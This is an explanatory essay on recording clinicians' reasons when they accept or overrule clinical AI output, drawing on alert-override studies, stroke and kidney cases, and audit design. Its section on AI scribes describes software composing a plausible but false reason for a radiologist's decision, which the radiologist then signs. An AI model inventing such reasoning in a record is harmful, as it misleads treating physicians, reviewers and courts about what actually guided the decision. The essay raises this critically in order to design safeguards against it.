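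In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a longer record the more the software influences the treatment. For a prediction about one patient, they would record where the input data came from, the model version, the estimate, its uncertainty and the clinician's interpretation. If the software ranks treatments, they would add the basis for the ranking and how it influenced the decision. Nobody has tested this scheme in practice, but the surgeon who removed the healthy kidney would have needed most of those fields. The stroke software gave no estimate or uncertainty to record.

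Clinicians can't write a note like this for every output they see, so the hospital can require one only for the irreversible decisions on its list. A hospital that reads ten scans a night would need about one note a night for overruled stroke flags.

### Two notes for the stroke case

The radiologist could write this:

> AI reviewed, disagree.

Or this, in 52 words:

> The AI flagged the scan as "abnormal" but gave no location. I did not accept the flag as a sign of bleeding. After seeing it, I looked through all the slices again and saw no blood. An old left frontal scar, also on the 2023 scan, may explain the flag. I considered asking for a second reader before t-PA, but none was available within ten minutes. I phoned Dr Shah in the emergency department about the flag and my reading.

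A radiologist could honestly write the short note after studying the scan for three minutes or after glancing at the flag and dismissing it. The note proves only that the radiologist knew about the flag, which helps the patient's lawyer but not the defence.

A reviewer can check almost every statement in the longer note, so it would be risky to invent. The 2023 scan will show whether the scar was there. The image-viewer log may show whether the radiologist scrolled through the slices again, the phone record should show the call, and the rota should show whether a second reader was on duty. Dr Shah can confirm what the radiologist told her.

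Even with the longer note, the radiologist missed a bleed and, if the bleed was obvious, fell below the standard of care. But reviewers would no longer have to argue about whether the radiologist had considered the flag. They could ask whether a competent colleague would have found the bleed on a second look, and whether the scar was a reasonable explanation. The hospital would also learn that it had no second reader available at that hour.

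The phone call matters more to the patient than the note does, because the emergency physician might otherwise give t-PA without knowing that the report contradicted a flag.

### What doctors write when an alert asks for a reason

Most of the evidence on recorded reasons comes from prescribing alerts, which warn doctors about allergies, doses or drugs that interact. Many record systems have asked doctors for a reason when they override an alert. These older systems mostly applied fixed rules, so their results don't measure current AI, but they do show what people write when they have to fill in a box to continue.

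*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across these studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are wide partly because the alerts differed. Reviewers usually accepted an override of a duplicate-drug warning, but were much less likely to accept one of a warning about a drug dose for a patient with poor kidney function.

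A doctor can be right to override an alert and still give an inaccurate reason. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode 60.2% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. They then checked the patients' charts to see whether the doctors had done what they said they would do.

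| Reason the doctor selected | Appropriate overrides checked | Doctor did it, according to the chart |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 21 (60%) |

The most common reason was therefore untrue about two times in three, at least among doctors who overrode alerts unusually often. Some of them may have meant to order the test and forgotten. A reviewer who trusted the recorded reason would still have believed that patients were being monitored when most weren't.

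In the same charts, doctors had overridden 80 alerts with the reason "other" and no explanation. The researchers found a possible reason elsewhere in the notes for 70 of these overrides. A missing explanation in the alert is therefore weak evidence that the doctor had no reason.

Larger systems have produced even less informative records. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed more than 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh from 2015 to 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. In 37.7% of the overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of the overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such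 as "CCCC".

This is the strongest evidence for the objection that compulsory reasons become boilerplate. But these doctors faced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered for inpatients, and almost 80% of all alerts concerned duplicate drugs. Nobody could write a thoughtful explanation that often. The stroke radiologist would face the question about once a night, and the answer could affect whether the patient lived.

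The timing of the question also matters. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a prompt about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, used in a trial in 2021 and 2022. Doctors had to accept the advice, postpone the prompt or give a reason for overriding it before they could continue. They overrode 59.6% of 1,243 prompts. Some of their comments were excellent, such as "Angioedema to ACE!", which meant that the patient had once reacted to this type of drug with dangerous swelling. Another doctor typed only "x", which gave no reason.

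The prompt appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, often before the doctor had seen the patient. One doctor complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." Doctors could postpone the prompt without explanation, and they did so 14.6% of the time. The researchers think this may have been a way of avoiding the question. In four cases, a doctor apparently ordered a drug from the prompt by mistake.

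A hospital should therefore ask the stroke radiologist for a reason when they sign "no bleed" on a flagged scan, because they have formed an opinion by then. It should also let them continue without answering and have the system record "no reason given". Requiring an answer could delay t-PA, and "no reason given" is more useful to an auditor than an invented explanation.

The reason field should prompt the clinician for a fact about the patient. If a menu offers "clinical judgement" as an option, most clinicians will choose it. A question such as "What on the scan decided it?" is harder to answer with boilerplate, though a clinician can still enter something meaningless.

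### Whether clinicians are right when they overrule AI

Newer software can interrupt doctors less often. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports on MedGuard, a machine-learning tool that looks for mismatches between prescriptions and diagnoses. It raised an alert for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the recommendations, a much better response than in the Riyadh hospitals. However, accepting a recommendation could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier than changing a treatment.

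Recent studies of diagnostic AI have checked disagreements between clinicians and the AI against the correct diagnosis, with opposite results. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They rejected the AI's advice in 104 of these cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in 33. They accepted the advice in the other 395 and were correct in 379.

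By contrast, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. In 86 instances, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), the AI's output differed in some way from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and an expert who reviewed the differences agreed with the report in all but two.

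The studies differed in who took part and what they counted. The ear study included many trainees, the fracture study counted only disagreements shared by five or more radiologists, and some of the lung disagreements were about the size of a harmless nodule. An investigator therefore can't assume that a clinician who overrules AI is usually right or usually wrong. That depends on the tool, the patients and the clinician, so the investigator needs the facts behind the particular decision.

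These figures show whether the clinicians' diagnoses were correct, not whether a written reason would have been accurate. No published study appears to have checked clinicians' written reasons for overruling diagnostic AI the way Slight and colleagues checked "will monitor".

### Why following the output needs a reason too

If hospitals ask for a reason only when the clinician disagrees with the AI, as many will be tempted to do, the kidney surgeon who removed a healthy organ after following a wrong rating would have nothing to write. Disagreeing already takes extra work, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out, and this rule would add more.

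A form that records reasons only when clinicians overrule the AI would also miss clinicians who abandon a correct opinion. In the ear study, AI support corrected 384 initial errors, so following it was usually a good idea. But 13 assessments began with a correct diagnosis that differed from the AI's and ended with a wrong one.

"Followed" can also describe two quite different decisions. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in complex decisions, separates confirmation, where the clinician already had a plan and the AI agreed with it, from acceptance, where the clinician had no plan and adopted the AI's. A surgeon who had already diagnosed cancer from the scan had two opinions in favour of operating. One who adopted the software's rating had only one. The record should show which it was:

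> AI rating: probably malignant. Agrees with my opinion, recorded before I saw the rating: 5 cm solid mass, takes up contrast, no fat. Biopsy offered, patient declined. Kidney cancer meeting agreed removal, 4 March.

Even if the mass turned out to be benign, a reviewer could see that the surgeon had not based the decision on the rating. *AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), from the malpractice insurer PICA, similarly advises physicians to record how they evaluated a recommendation and whether they accepted, modified or rejected it.

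A stroke radiologist who agrees with the software rarely needs to write a separate note, because a good report already includes the reason, such as "Blood in the right basal ganglia, 2 cm." A doctor who withdraws life support based on a prediction needs a fuller record, including the results of the bedside tests.

People don't always know what influenced them. Participants in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* often agreed with the AI's information afterwards but denied that it had affected their decision. They may have been right, but nobody can check such a denial. This is another reason to ask clinicians what they saw and did, which a reviewer can compare with the scan.

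### Emergencies and late entries

The 52-word stroke note takes about 20 seconds to dictate at ordinary speaking speed, which is short compared with the seven and a half minutes between the signed report and the order for t-PA in the invented timeline. But a radiologist with another suspected stroke waiting may not have 20 seconds. If there isn't time for both the note and a call to the emergency physician, the call should come first, because the physician can still act on the warning.

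A late entry is acceptable if nobody could mistake it for one made at the time. It should give the time of writing, the time of the decision and whether the writer already knew what had happened to the patient:

> Late entry, 03:05, for decision at 02:11. I do not know how the patient is.

The rest of the note then follows as usual, and the original report stays unchanged. The hospital could set the end of the shift as the deadline. After that, or once the radiologist has heard about the injury, any explanation belongs in a separate statement to the investigator.

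Clinicians who must record their reason before the outcome is known can still invent one, but they can't choose it to fit the outcome. For example, a radiologist who has not yet heard about a bleed can't know which facts a lawyer will ask about.

### Notes written for lawyers

Some clinicians fear that they will end up writing for a courtroom, which might produce sentences such as "AI output reviewed and independent clinical judgement exercised in accordance with the standard of care". That sentence contains no information about the patient and would be of little use to a lawyer. A better test is whether the note would help the emergency physician decide about t-PA. Notes on the scar, the missing second reader and the unexplained flag would all help with that decision.

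Leaving out the note does not resolve the more serious worry, which is that a recorded disagreement will help the patient win in court. The hospital's systems already record the disagreement, because they hold the "abnormal" flag and the signed report of no bleed. The worry is understandable, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed what the AI had caught.

The note adds proof that the radiologist knew about the flag. A radiologist who dismissed it carelessly might be better off in court without that proof, although one who claims not to have seen the flag can be criticized for not looking. A radiologist who rechecked the scan but wrote nothing loses the best evidence of having done so. The note therefore tends to help careful clinicians and expose careless ones. A hospital can't honestly promise its staff that a note will always protect them, which is why some proposals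 attach legal protection to writing one.

### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded conversation, a dictation or the rest of the patient's file. It can save clinicians a lot of typing, but it can also write a reason that the clinician never had.

Suppose a scribe has access to the stroke flag, the report of no bleed and the patient's history of an old stroke. It might produce: "AI flag considered. Appearance consistent with chronic change; no acute haemorrhage on careful review." The radiologist, who had ignored the flag, finds this plausible and signs it. The file now contains a false explanation that looks better than what many conscientious doctors would write. It could mislead the emergency physician that night and a court three years later.

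*AI in clinical documentation* (Castro, 2026), a physician's opinion article, describes a similar scene in which a doctor signs a polished note he mostly did not write. Castro argues that "clicking 'sign' is not the same as authorship" and wants hospitals to label AI-generated content and keep evidence that a clinician engaged with it. This is right but incomplete, because an investigator could not tell from a label on the whole note who supplied the sentence about chronic change.

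A safer rule would let the scribe transcribe a reason that the radiologist spoke aloud. A recording of the call to Dr Shah might be the best record of all. The hospital should switch off the scribe's ability to compose reasons from other documents for the four fields that only the clinician can fill in. The scribe can enter the output, the version and the times, and leave the deciding facts blank until the radiologist dictates them.

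The hospital should also keep the first draft and the clinician's edits for as long as it keeps the note. If the draft already contained the reason and the radiologist signed it unchanged four seconds later, a reviewer should give that reason little weight. The system could also compare the draft with the logs. A statement that the radiologist rechecked every slice should trigger a warning if nobody reopened the scan.

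Developers' accuracy figures cannot replace these controls. Medical Protection's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* describes a Pieces Technologies product that generated progress notes and discharge summaries in a US hospital, and says the company claimed a particular rate of invented content. Texas's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were misleading, and the company settled in 2024 while denying wrongdoing. Even an accurate rate might leave out invented reasoning. "Consistent with chronic change" may be a fair description of the scan, so someone checking the note against the images could find no error, even though the note falsely implies that the radiologist thought so.

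### A monthly audit of the reasons

A hospital needs someone to read a sample of its notes each month and compare them with the scans and logs, because counting notes doesn't show whether they are any good. For example, a reasonable sample would be 60 records, 30 in which the clinician overruled the AI's output and 30 in which the clinician followed it. At five minutes per record, the review would take one person five hours.

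A random sample of 30 overrule notes can reveal a common fault. If one note in ten has copied wording, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. But it is too small to give a precise monthly score. If 80% of the 30 notes are adequate, the true share could plausibly be 14 percentage points higher or lower. Pooling a year's samples narrows that margin to about four points. Alsaidan and colleagues needed 307 alerts for a margin of five or six points.

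The hospital that reads ten head scans a night would have about 29 overruled stroke flags a month, so it could check them all. A larger group would have to check a sample. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, an older study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, is a good model. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, 200 from doctors who overrode warnings frequently and 100 from the other doctors. One researcher reviewed the charts, a physician checked each case and a third person settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know any doctor's override rate.

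The auditor should draw the sample from the software's log, since a sample of notes would leave out every decision that has no note. The auditor should also read each recorded reason before learning what happened to the patient.

| What to count | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reasons | Match flagged scans in the log with the notes | Blanks on quiet nights as well as busy ones |
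| Specific reasons | Ask whether the sentence would fit another patient equally well | Identical wording in many files |
| Accurate reasons | Compare the stated facts with the images, earlier scans and phone records | The scar or the phone call did not exist |
| Overrules by each clinician | Compare with colleagues who read similar scans | No overrules at all |
| Time of writing | Compare with the decision and with the first news of harm | Reasons that appear only after a bad outcome |

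A clinician who never overrules the software warrants closer review. In the invented stroke figures, radiologists overrule 53% of flags, so the chance of a radiologist overruling none of ten is less than one in a thousand. With more accurate software, overruling none might be normal. Sánchez notes that a high override rate is also ambiguous, because it can reflect fatigue with constant alerts. Written reasons help to tell these explanations apart.

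Comparisons of override rates also have to account for differences between patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Emergency doctors overrode 3 of 75 warnings, while rheumatologists overrode 64 of 112. Across all specialties, 845 of the 882 overrides involved patients who had taken such drugs before, so a rheumatologist with many long-term patients might override more often for good reason rather than because of a different attitude to the warnings.

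Reasons written down late are easiest to interpret when the hospital looks at many of them together. Suppose radiologists write 10% of their notes late when the patient does well and 60% when the patient is harmed. Busy shifts can't easily explain that difference, and the hospital should suspect that people are writing notes to defend themselves. Because few patients suffer serious harm, the pattern may take a year of records to appear.

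If every weak note leads to a reprimand, staff will soon learn to write notes to satisfy the auditor. The hospital should keep the monthly audit separate from discipline, unless the audit finds dishonesty, and should show staff that it uses what they write. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) analyzed why clinicians rejected prompts to stop certain medicines, and found that they more often commented that the guideline needed improvement than that they agreed with it. A hospital can investigate such complaints. If clinicians attribute false flags to old scars in 12 of a month's 30 stroke notes, the hospital can take those 12 scans to the developer and ask for a version that distinguishes scars from blood.
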